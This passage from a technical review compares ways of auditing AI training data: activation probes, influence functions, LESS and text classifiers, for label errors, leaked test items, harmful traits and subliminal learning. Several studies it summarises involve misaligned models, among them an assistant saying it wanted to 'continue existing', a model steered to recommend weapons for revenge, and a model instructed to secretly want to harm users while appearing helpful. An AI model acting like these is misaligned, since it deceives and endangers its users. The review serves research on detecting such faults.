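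If the error rates in Zhu and colleagues' samples of flagged and unflagged comments hold across the full dataset, the method found about 10% of the label errors. They conclude that it finds 69%, since 415 of the 604 errors were in the flagged sample. But the two samples were the same size, whereas the method flagged only 4.82% of the comments in the full dataset. Some of the errors it missed may be differences of opinion about what counts as toxic.

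Retraining on the corrected labels still improved the classifiers. On the comments that human annotators had checked, the F1 for toxicity rose from 47% to 54% for BERT, an older language model, and from 41% to 55% for GPT-2. Part of the gain may come from labelling more comments as toxic, because 903 of the 1,000 sampled flags changed a label from non-toxic to toxic. A classifier trained on the new labels would find more of the toxic comments even if many of the changes were wrong. For three of the conversation datasets, accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on test examples where the old and new labels agreed. The researchers did not retrain a chat model, so the results don't show how label errors affect one.

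Ranking examples by a model's loss is simpler and may work as well or better. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned a model on part of the data and ranked the remaining examples by its loss, so that the labels to which it gave the lowest probability came first. This beat more complex error detectors. They also found that realistic human errors were harder to detect than the artificial ones researchers often use in tests, which is a reason to discount high detection rates from experiments with randomly swapped labels. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compared two other error detectors on three Russian text datasets and found that the benefit of filtering depended strongly on the dataset's size and initial noise level.

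### Errors that neighbours share

Comparing neighbours works best for isolated mistakes. If annotators make the same mistake on every similar record, the neighbours' labels match and the wrong labels look correct. If most labels in a neighbourhood are wrong, the method would flag the few correct ones. The labels that favoured compliance in OLMo 2's preference data may be a repeated mistake like this, because the same grading criteria produced all of them.

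*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds this concern into its training method by assuming that the chance of a reversed preference label depends on the content of the pair and on how the two responses relate. Zhu and colleagues instead assume that the error rate is constant, at least among similar texts.

Preference pairs are also difficult to compare with their neighbours because the label applies to the difference between two responses. Two pairs about the same medical question may have similar activations even though one contrasts a correct answer with a wrong one and the other contrasts a short answer with a long one.

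*RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model instead of neighbours. The researchers trained the model on all the human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its scores. These made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Models trained with DPO on the changed labels improved more over the SFT model than those trained on the original labels. The researchers infer that the changes corrected more labels than they spoiled, but the changes may have helped mainly by making the labels more consistent. A reward model learns whatever most of the labels reward, so this method, like comparing neighbours, misses errors that most of the labels share. In Arena, voters overwhelmingly preferred unsafe answers to correct refusals, so the method might reverse the few labels that favour refusing.

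### Probes for text the model has seen

For leaked test items, the evidence lies in how a trained model responds to a text. A probe can test whether the activations differ between texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, train one as follows:

1. Collect texts similar to the ones in question that the model can't have seen, either because they appeared after its release or because ChatGPT has just written them.
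2. Randomly divide the texts in half, and fine-tune a copy of the model on one half.
3. Put every text into a short template that asks whether the statement is correct, run it through the copy, and record the last token's activation at one layer.
4. Fit a logistic regression that distinguishes the seen half from the unseen half.
5. Run the suspect text through the original model and apply the probe to its activation.

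The copy is necessary because an outside auditor usually has no list of what the original model trained on. The table compares the probe with the best of six methods that use the model's output probabilities. Each range covers two models and, for the probe, two sources of training texts.

| Test | Texts | Probe AUROC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia text about events | 0.66–0.70 | 0.66 |
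| ArxivMIA | Abstracts of research papers | 0.57–0.60 | 0.55–0.56 |
| PubMedQA | Test items leaked once | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CommonsenseQA | Test items leaked twice | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last two rows matter most for an audit because the correct answers are certain. Other researchers had deliberately trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model in those rows on the test items, and the probe did little better than chance. It might do better on items that a model has seen many times, or on larger models, since its accuracy on ArxivMIA rose as model size increased from 3 to 13 billion parameters.

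On WikiMIA and ArxivMIA, with the threshold set to flag 5% of unseen texts, the probe caught about 12% of the seen ones on average. If 1,000 of 100,000 texts had leaked, it would find about 120 of them and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms. The probe also has to be trained on texts about the same subject as those it checks. When Liu and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia texts and tested it on research abstracts, the AUROC was 0.52, compared with 0.57 for a probe trained on abstracts.

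### Whether the probe detects training or date

Even the better results may not show that a model remembers a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced WikiMIA, took its seen texts from before the models were trained and its unseen texts from after. ArxivMIA also uses recent abstracts as its unseen texts. A method can therefore score above chance by detecting mentions of recent events or new research topics.

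*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) used simple classifiers, without access to the language model, to reliably separate texts seen in training from unseen texts in common benchmarks. Success on those benchmarks therefore doesn't prove that a method detects whether a text was in the training data. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, used only a word-count classifier and found strong differences between seen and unseen texts in all six datasets it examined.

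The objection applies mainly to how Liu and colleagues tested their probe, and less to how they trained it. They divided the probe's training texts at random, so it couldn't learn to separate the halves by date. But the original model may process a text about familiar events differently from one about events after its training, whether or not it has seen that exact text. The probe could therefore label a text as seen when the model is only familiar with the events it describes. The PubMedQA and CommonsenseQA tests largely avoid this problem because their seen and unseen items come from the same datasets. The probe came closest to chance on these tests.

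*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that a single pass through a very large dataset leaves hardly any trace of an individual text to detect, and that seen and unseen texts often share so many phrases that the distinction between them blurs.

*Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) describes a newer detector based on which neurons are active and proposes that model owners use it to check for contamination. Owners who still have their training data can instead search it directly for test items, which also finds the records they need to remove. Activation-based detectors are more useful to outsiders who have a model's weights but not its data.

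## Comparison with gradient-based data attribution

Activations show how a model represents a training example, but the auditor has to infer what the model would learn from it. Gradients measure this learning more directly because they show how each parameter would change to make the example more probable. Gradient-based data attribution uses gradients to estimate how much each example contributes to a behaviour, but it takes much more computing time than projecting activations onto a direction.

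### Influence functions

The standard gradient method, the influence function, comes from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

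- φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer to a test prompt. Its gradient ∇φ shows how φ responds to a small change in each parameter.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training loss on z. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the dataset as a whole holds the parameters in place. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would raise the loss on other examples and enlarges those that other examples barely constrain.

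The formula comes from adding z to the training loss with a small extra weight ε and finding how the best parameters move as ε grows from zero. The gradient of this combined loss is zero at the best parameters and has to stay zero as they move. This gives H × (change in parameters per unit of ε) + ∇L(z) = 0, so the parameters change by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of ε. Multiplying by ∇φ gives the resulting change in behaviour.

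Suppose a model has two parameters, ∇φ is (1, 1), and the Hessian H is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5. Example A has the gradient (−4, 0), so its influence is 4/4 = 1. Example B has the gradient (0, −2), so its influence is 2/0.5 = 4. Without the Hessian, A would score 4 and B would score 2, so A would rank above B instead of below it.

The full Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Older methods avoid writing the matrix out, but they often need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

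Grosse and colleagues used a faster approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, that part has 256 trillion entries, while the small matrices have about 16 million each. Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert their combination. EK-FAC then corrects the combination by measuring from data how sharply the loss curves along each of its main directions. In the researchers' tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older method.

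Even an exact calculation may not predict the effect of deleting z and retraining from the start. The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and large networks have many equally good solutions. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the result more narrowly, as the effect of training the finished model a little more on z while keeping it close to its current parameters and outputs.

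An influential example also doesn't have to look like the behaviour it influences. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with and without sentences containing a chosen grammatical feature, such as "himself" or "herself" referring back to a subject. It then checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the feature. An auditor who discards every flagged record without a visible fault could therefore discard correct findings.

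### LESS, a cheaper gradient method

LESS leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, designed it to select data that teaches a particular skill, but an auditor can give it examples of an unwanted behaviour instead. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four passes, and save a checkpoint after each pass.
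2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that each training example would cause. This takes account of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which rescales each gradient according to earlier ones.
3. Compress each update to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
4. Compute and compress the gradients of a few examples of the target behaviour, and average them.
5. Score each training example by the cosine similarity between its update and that average, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints.

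Cosine similarity stops short responses from dominating the ranking, a problem He and colleagues also had with raw gradients. The compressed updates can be reused, so checking the same dataset for a second behaviour takes little extra compute. But in the OLMo 2 audit, LESS took about ten times as much compute as the probe and reduced harmful responses less at the largest edit size.

### Concept Influence

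If φ comes from a single test answer, the highest-ranked training examples may share only the answer's wording. Grosse and colleagues saw this when they traced an AI assistant's statement that it wanted to "continue existing" to training data. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top results included a passage about Anglican churches in colonial America that contained similar words. But for the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks why its crew must leave.

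Kowal and colleagues found the same weakness in a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and added remarks about identity verification and free-speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data by SAE features and calculated each group's influence on this answer. The ordinary influence function ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest.

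Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the loss on the test answer with the activation of a direction v:

concept influence(z) = −∇[v · a(x_test)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here a(x_test) is the model's activation on the test text. The formula estimates how much more strongly the trait would appear in that activation if z were given slightly more weight in training. With a direction for "evil", the top groups for the revenge answer were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from the bad half of the training data. This is only one example, but removing whole groups and retraining also worked better with Concept Influence than with the ordinary influence function.

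### From Concept Influence to the projection scores

Kowal and colleagues use the same formula to explain why the much simpler projection scores might work. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation at the chosen layer. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how each entry of the activation changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, ∇L(z) = J_trainᵀ g and ∇[v · a(x_test)] = J_testᵀ v. The simplification then takes four steps:

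1. Set the Hessian to the identity matrix, which gives −vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ g.
2. Set the product J_test J_trainᵀ, called the kernel, to the identity as well. This leaves −v · g.
3. Replace −g with the activation of the training response minus that of the model's own response. The result is the projection difference, v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].
4. Drop the model's own response, which leaves the raw projection, v · a(x, y).

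Kowal and colleagues' version omits the minus sign, but step 3 needs it because training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against the gradient.

The first step, like LESS, ignores how the rest of the data constrains the parameters. The second, more drastic step sets the kernel to the identity. The kernel measures how much an update on the training text changes the model's activations on the test text, so this step assumes that every training example carries over to the test prompt equally well. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (−1, −0.5), the simplified score is 1.0. The example would get the same score even if the two texts depended on entirely different parameters, in which case the kernel would be zero and the example would have no influence on the test prompt.

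Step 3 is only a proportionality argument. Kowal and colleagues reason that a large loss gradient goes with a large gap between the two activations, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a model is about equally likely to answer with a joke or a plain fact, the activations for those answers could be far apart even though a small update would make the model favour either one. The derivation therefore gives a reason to try the projection scores, but only retraining can show how well they work.

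### Removing examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half sound and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and flawed solutions to GSM8K maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, ranked the examples with four methods, and retrained after removing the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones. An LLM judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. For the two gradient methods, φ came from the fine-tuned model's own answers, usually the five that showed the trait most strongly.

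For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Projection scores did better than ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets, where the bad data resembles the behaviour being tested. On the flawed maths dataset, raw projection sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

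A problem from the maths data suggests why. Betty has $95 towards a $100 wallet, and the flawed answer says she needs no more money because most shops would let her have it. Nothing in that answer sounds evil, so its activation may be far from the evil direction, even if training on many such answers moves the model in that direction. The assumption in step 2 is least plausible here, since a maths problem and a question about revenge have little in common.

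The gradient methods had no such advantage elsewhere. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference gave the best results on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answers helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods for both traits.

Training on a small part of the data could also cause more misalignment than training on all of it. The full insecure-code dataset gave Qwen an evil score of about 1, while the most influential examples alone raised it to about 10. In Llama, the same code caused no misalignment, so that dataset provides little evidence about which method ranks examples best.

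| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Hours per 100,000 at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 57 | 1.6 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 3.9 |
| Influence function | 1,161 | 32.3 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 32.5 |

The times for the last two methods exclude estimating and inverting the Hessian. To keep this manageable, Kowal and colleagues estimated the Hessian from 5,000 examples by default and used only the model's attention layers. Unlike the projection scores, the gradient methods also need a model that has already trained on the data.

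Rankings from the two families agreed only weakly. Scores that used a direction, including Concept Influence, mostly correlated more with each other than the projection scores did with ordinary influence functions. The two gradient methods correlated with each other at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, and less on medical advice. Methods that disagree this much can still all reduce misalignment when half the data is bad, because removing any large share of the bad half will help. The datasets are therefore a lenient test of how well each method ranks individual examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) combines both kinds of evidence by describing each example with the activation of the last prompt token and a gradient at the first response token.

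### Filtering a real instruction dataset

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OASST1, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. They ranked its English conversations by their estimated contribution to the evil trait and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on only those ranked safest. They chose this older model because Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well without fine-tuning. Raw projection gave the best overall result.

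| Training data | Evil score (0–100) | Instruction following (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by raw projection | 0.8 | 67 |

The model learned to follow instructions equally well from a twentieth of the data, which is an impressive gain in efficiency. The safety result is much less impressive, because all three evil scores are close to zero on a scale of 100 and the improvement over the full dataset is 1.5 points. Kowal and colleagues picked this result from many combinations of method and dataset size, so chance may have contributed. Harm also rose with the amount of training data, so part of the improvement probably came from training on less. A random 5% of the conversations would be a fairer comparison than the full dataset.

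### The DATE-LM benchmark

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared activations and gradients more directly in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and ranked the data by similarity to 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. The simplest score was the activation similarity that He and colleagues had used on Alpaca and Dolly.

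They then made the task harder by adding conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. The table shows how well each score ranked the unsafe examples before and after this change, averaged over three sources of unsafe data. A perfect ranking would get 1, and a random one would get less than 0.01.

| Model | Activations | Gradient cosine | LESS | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.672 → 0.498 | 0.584 → 0.466 | 0.704 → 0.515 | 0.571 → 0.313 |
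| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.759 → 0.597 | 0.686 → 0.510 | 0.695 → 0.481 | 0.609 → 0.334 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 → 0.585 | 0.567 → 0.442 | 0.627 → 0.372 | not run |

Activations did best in both Llama models, and EK-FAC did worse than the gradient scores that take less compute in nearly every case. Every method lost accuracy once the data included refusals, because a refusal shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with the harmful request. The reference examples were all unsafe, so adding safe ones and scoring the difference, as LARF does, might prevent many of these mistakes.

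The retraining results point the other way. After removing the 30 top-ranked examples from the easier version of the data, Jiao and colleagues retrained each model and measured how often it gave clearly unsafe answers. The rate was lower with LESS than with activations for all three models and all three sources of unsafe data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
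|---|---|---|---|
| With all the unsafe examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Without the 30 ranked highest by activations | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Without the 30 ranked highest by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Without any unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS may have picked out the unsafe examples that mattered most to the model, even though it found fewer of them. But some of these figures are hard to explain as effects of the removed data. Removing a set made up almost entirely of unsafe examples raised the JailbreakBench rate from 60% to 74%, and on ToxicChat, removing 30 examples appeared to work better than removing all 97. The rates are consistent with tests of only 10 to 30 prompts, each answered five times, so noise could account for much of the difference. LESS's lead in all nine comparisons is still some evidence in its favour.

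The choice of target examples can matter more than the choice of method. When Jiao and colleagues replaced the reference answers with unsafe answers written by Pythia-1B, LESS's score on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.002. This is a serious problem for audits after training, which often start from the model's own bad answers. Kowal and colleagues did get useful rankings from such answers, but they used larger models and only the clearest examples of the trait.

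DATE-LM also includes tasks unrelated to safety. In one, Jiao and colleagues selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to improve a model's performance on a benchmark. LESS did no better than random selection on any of the three benchmarks, while a weighted average of activations did better on two and equalled it on the third.

Gradients were better than activations for tracing false facts in the two smaller models tested, but not in the largest. The training data repeatedly substituted one name for another, such as Google for Microsoft, and each method had to find the examples behind a model's wrong answers. In Pythia-1B, gradient cosine found 49% of them in its top 50 results, compared with 38% for activations. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.2-1B, at 58% to 55%, and disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B, where both found about 63%.

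### Influence functions on preference labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the gradient approach to preference pairs. Using 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, they swapped the labels on 6.56% to favour longer responses in one test, and on 4.17% to favour more sycophantic responses in another. They trained Llama-3-8B as a reward model on each altered dataset and estimated how much each training pair raised the model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs.

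The trusted pairs determine what the method finds. Min and colleagues used pairs in which the better response was also short to detect length bias, and pairs in which the better response was helpful and objective to detect sycophancy. The influence scores identified the swapped labels with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for detectors based on distance or on the reward model's uncertainty. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from a different dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.620.

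The method also found labeling errors that nobody had planted. Human annotators checked the 100 original pairs that the length test ranked as most harmful and judged 47 of the labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. Swapping all 100 flagged labels would have corrected those 47 but made 38 correct ones wrong, and the other 15 pairs were ties. Min and colleagues retrained the reward model with swapped labels, and its accuracy on the trusted pairs improved. But they had also used those pairs to choose which labels to swap, so this doesn't show that the reward model improved more generally.

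To reduce computing requirements, the study used DataInf, an approximation that replaces the inverse Hessian with dot products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, compared with 28.8 hours without compression. Once the gradients were ready, scoring took about 90 seconds, so trying a new set of trusted pairs is quick. The study didn't score pairs using a trait direction, so it can't show whether that less compute-intensive method would have found the same labels.

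### When gradients are worth the cost

Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient methods when the training data and the behaviour concern very different subjects, and projections when the subjects are similar. Their maths results support this advice, though only for one trait in one model. An auditor can't always tell in advance which case applies, but can score a random sample of 1,000 examples both ways. This takes about 20 minutes for the gradients, plus the time for the Hessian. If the rankings differ sharply, retraining on the top examples from each method would show which is more useful.

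Gradients may also help when every record is bad and the auditor wants to know which ones matter most. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each result is an average over 12 training runs, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. However, a model that is misaligned 40% of the time is still unusable. The study did not test projections, which might also separate mildly bad advice from the worst.

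The same experiments suggest that using the Hessian rarely improves results enough to justify the extra computation. Gradient cosine, which doesn't use the Hessian, did almost as well as EK-FAC on all three advice datasets that Paulo and colleagues compared, and in DATE-LM it usually did better. EK-FAC took 12 hours on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 1.25 hours for gradient cosine, and Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter model. Scores from one model also worked less well for filtering another model's data, so a developer may have to repeat the calculation for each new model.

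Projections are the better choice for a first pass over a large dataset. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, a million examples would take about 16 hours with raw projection and more than 13 days with influence functions. Influence functions make the most sense for a dataset of a few thousand examples, for a harm that projections have failed to explain after retraining, or for a fault such as a false fact, for which the auditor has examples but no direction.

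## Comparison with text classifiers and language-model judges

Projections and gradients both require access to a model's parameters, usually those of the model that will be trained on the data. Text-based filters require only the data, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most leading developers use some form of them. Activations are therefore worth using only where they reveal faults that these filters miss.

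### Keyword rules, trained classifiers and judges

A keyword rule flags records that contain listed terms. It takes almost no computation, but it can't distinguish a computer virus from a biological one. A trained classifier, often a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, uses context but may fail on text unlike those examples. An LLM judge can work from written instructions alone, but it usually takes the most computation per record.

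Anthropic compared several versions of these in a search for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe the main options:

| Method | What it measures | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity matching | Density of listed harmful terms | Lowest |
| FastText | Learned weights for words and word pairs | Orders of magnitude less than a small language model |
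| Fine-tuned classifier | Similarity to labelled harmful documents | One small language model |
| Holdout loss | Whether a model specialised in harmful text finds the document much more predictable than an ordinary model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Prompted judge | Violations of a written list of rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The prompted judge had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole pretraining corpus would have been too expensive, so the researchers scanned it with the small classifier. They also tried using the judge as a second step after the classifier. Models trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data, so the filter had failed.

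The researchers measured F1 on documents written by language models, and they suspect that real web pages were too different from those documents. A judge's accuracy on test examples can therefore mislead an auditor, as can a persuasive ranking by activations, so both need to be tested by retraining.

Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not drop significantly. Both training sets had the same number of documents, which rules out a smaller dataset as the cause.

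### Filtering at the scale of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological weapons from the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained on 550 billion tokens. Their pipeline has two stages:

1. Llama-3.3-70B extracts key terms from 24,453 specialist biology documents. A program then searches the training data and passes on any document with at least two of these terms.
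2. ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores the documents that the search passed on. The pipeline removes those above a threshold.

The keyword search cleared more than 91% of the pretraining documents, so the classifier processed only the rest. The classifier used 0.83% of the total training computation, and the full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. The researchers also trained a model on data filtered by keywords alone. The keyword filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier in that final stage reduced the share of documents removed there to 4.96%.

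The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but did no better than chance on questions about the filtered topics when the possible answers weren't listed. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. They could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

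These results concern knowledge, but most alignment faults are tendencies, such as flattery or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate after safety training. They suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because those come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any specific knowledge. It may even need examples of harmful behaviour to learn what to avoid.

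A model's tendencies may still depend on some kinds of pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models of the same size that differed only in their pretraining text about AI systems, and concluded that the way this text portrays AI affects how aligned the models become. An audit for such effects would have to look for portrayals of AI behaviour, and searching for a list of technical terms would miss most of them.

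### Token labels from a sparse autoencoder

Rathi and Radford's filter works on individual tokens, and it uses model internals twice. They removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge:

1. They took an existing SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and had language models describe its features and select the medical ones. After dropping unreliable descriptions, they had 600 features.
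2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any medical activity, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".
3. They trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations of a much smaller model with 224 million parameters, which processes text in both directions.
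4. They ran the small model and its probe on the whole pretraining corpus, and either replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder or left them in place without training the model to predict them.

Running the SAE on the full corpus would have taken too much compute, and the researchers note that SAEs are generally worse classifiers than linear probes. The probe reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large, a larger model.

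The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a far smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computation. The document classifier had the higher F1, at 0.941, so token replacement worked better because it removed medical phrases inside otherwise ordinary documents and kept the harmless text around them.

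Using Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the SAE to label the data made the resulting filters only slightly worse. Claude labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token inherited the label.

This method is hard to classify as activation-based or text-based, because any neural text classifier also computes activations and turns them into a score. Rathi and Radford's probe uses a separate model's activations to detect what a token is about, so it has more in common with a moderation classifier than with the projection difference. They acknowledge that their filter could miss any tokens that strongly affect a capability without containing knowledge of the subject.

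### What a record says and what it would change

A text classifier scores the content of a record, while the projection difference estimates how far the record departs from what a particular model already does. Suppose thousands of training responses open with "Great question!" before a correct answer. A moderation classifier would pass all of them. If the model already opens its answers this way, the projection difference on a flattery direction would be near zero. If the model normally goes straight to the answer, the difference would be positive, and training would probably teach it to open with flattery.

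The raw projection has no such baseline, so in this respect it is closer to a text classifier. It can still detect properties that a moderation classifier was not trained to find. For example, LARF identified ordinary instruction data that weakens refusals.

A judge can also consider a row's likely effect on a model, as well as its content. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues prompted a judge to predict whether a model fine-tuned on many rows like the one shown would drift towards misalignment. The judge has to answer from general knowledge of how models learn. An auditor could give it more information by including the model's own response to the row's prompt. The projection difference uses this response as its baseline, so generating it would take the same extra compute.

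*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen of its content and still make a model misaligned.

### Subliminal learning as a test case

Subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's unrelated output, is the hardest case for text filters. In the usual experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers remove every surface reference to the trait before training the student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues, who first demonstrated the effect in 2025, could not identify the trait with LLM judges or by putting many examples in a model's prompt.

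Hadley and Gultepe tested whether activations work better. They made Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B prefer a particular animal, by instruction or by steering, and had each write 30,000 lists of numbers per animal. They ran 512 lists from a steered model and 512 ordinary lists through the original model, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This difference did not correlate with the animal's direction, and steering with it produced no coherent preference. If an average over 512 examples contains no visible trace of the trait, projecting a single example onto the same direction is unlikely to be useful.

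Gradients worked in some cases. For lists from steered teachers, Gemma's average gradient correlated with the direction for the correct animal, and steering with that gradient moderately raised the preference for the animal. The correlation was weaker in Llama, where steering had no coherent effect. For lists from teachers with an instruction, neither activations nor gradients revealed anything in either model. The researchers say that even in the successful cases, they would probably not have recognised the trait without already knowing the animals' directions.

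This finding is hard to reconcile with *From Data to Behavior*, where some forecasts based on a dataset's average activation were close to the actual results. Hadley and Gultepe's test is more direct, but it covers only small models and preferences for animals.

Output probabilities may contain more of the signal. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, instructed Olmo 3 7B to secretly want to harm the user but to act helpful and honest. The model answered everyday questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change, and filters removed any answer that looked unusual. Amram then scored each answer x with the base model, the version from before fine-tuning:

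score(x) = log P(x | description A) − log P(x | description B)

Description A introduces an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and description B introduces an ordinary one. A positive score means the answer is more probable after description A than after description B. Amram summed the scores of 30 answers from the same source and compared the sum with the verdicts of two prompted judges. The table gives AUROCs.

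| Sources compared | Base model | GPT-4.1 as judge | Olmo 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret wish to harm or no instruction (answers) | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Love of owls or love of trains (numbers) | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Love of owls or love of eagles (numbers) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The judges failed completely in the first row, but in the third they did nearly as well as the base model. When Amram compared answers from an owl-loving model with those from a model with no instruction, Olmo 3, used as a judge, separated them perfectly.

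The base model needs many examples from one source. For owls and trains, a single list of numbers gave an AUROC of only 0.62. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, summing 30 of them increases the separation by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, which predicts an AUROC of about 0.95, close to the measured 0.96. The method could therefore help an auditor compare the models that wrote a dataset, but not pick out individual records. The auditor also has to guess the hidden trait to write the descriptions.

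The two studies disagree about what the signal is. Hadley and Gultepe found that adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They concluded that the trait passes mainly through accidental connections that the two models share. Amram found that Qwen's base model, from a different family, could detect the wish to harm nearly as well as Olmo's own base model, which accidental connections wouldn't explain. Both could be right, because written answers leave more room than lists of numbers for stylistic differences that any language model can detect.

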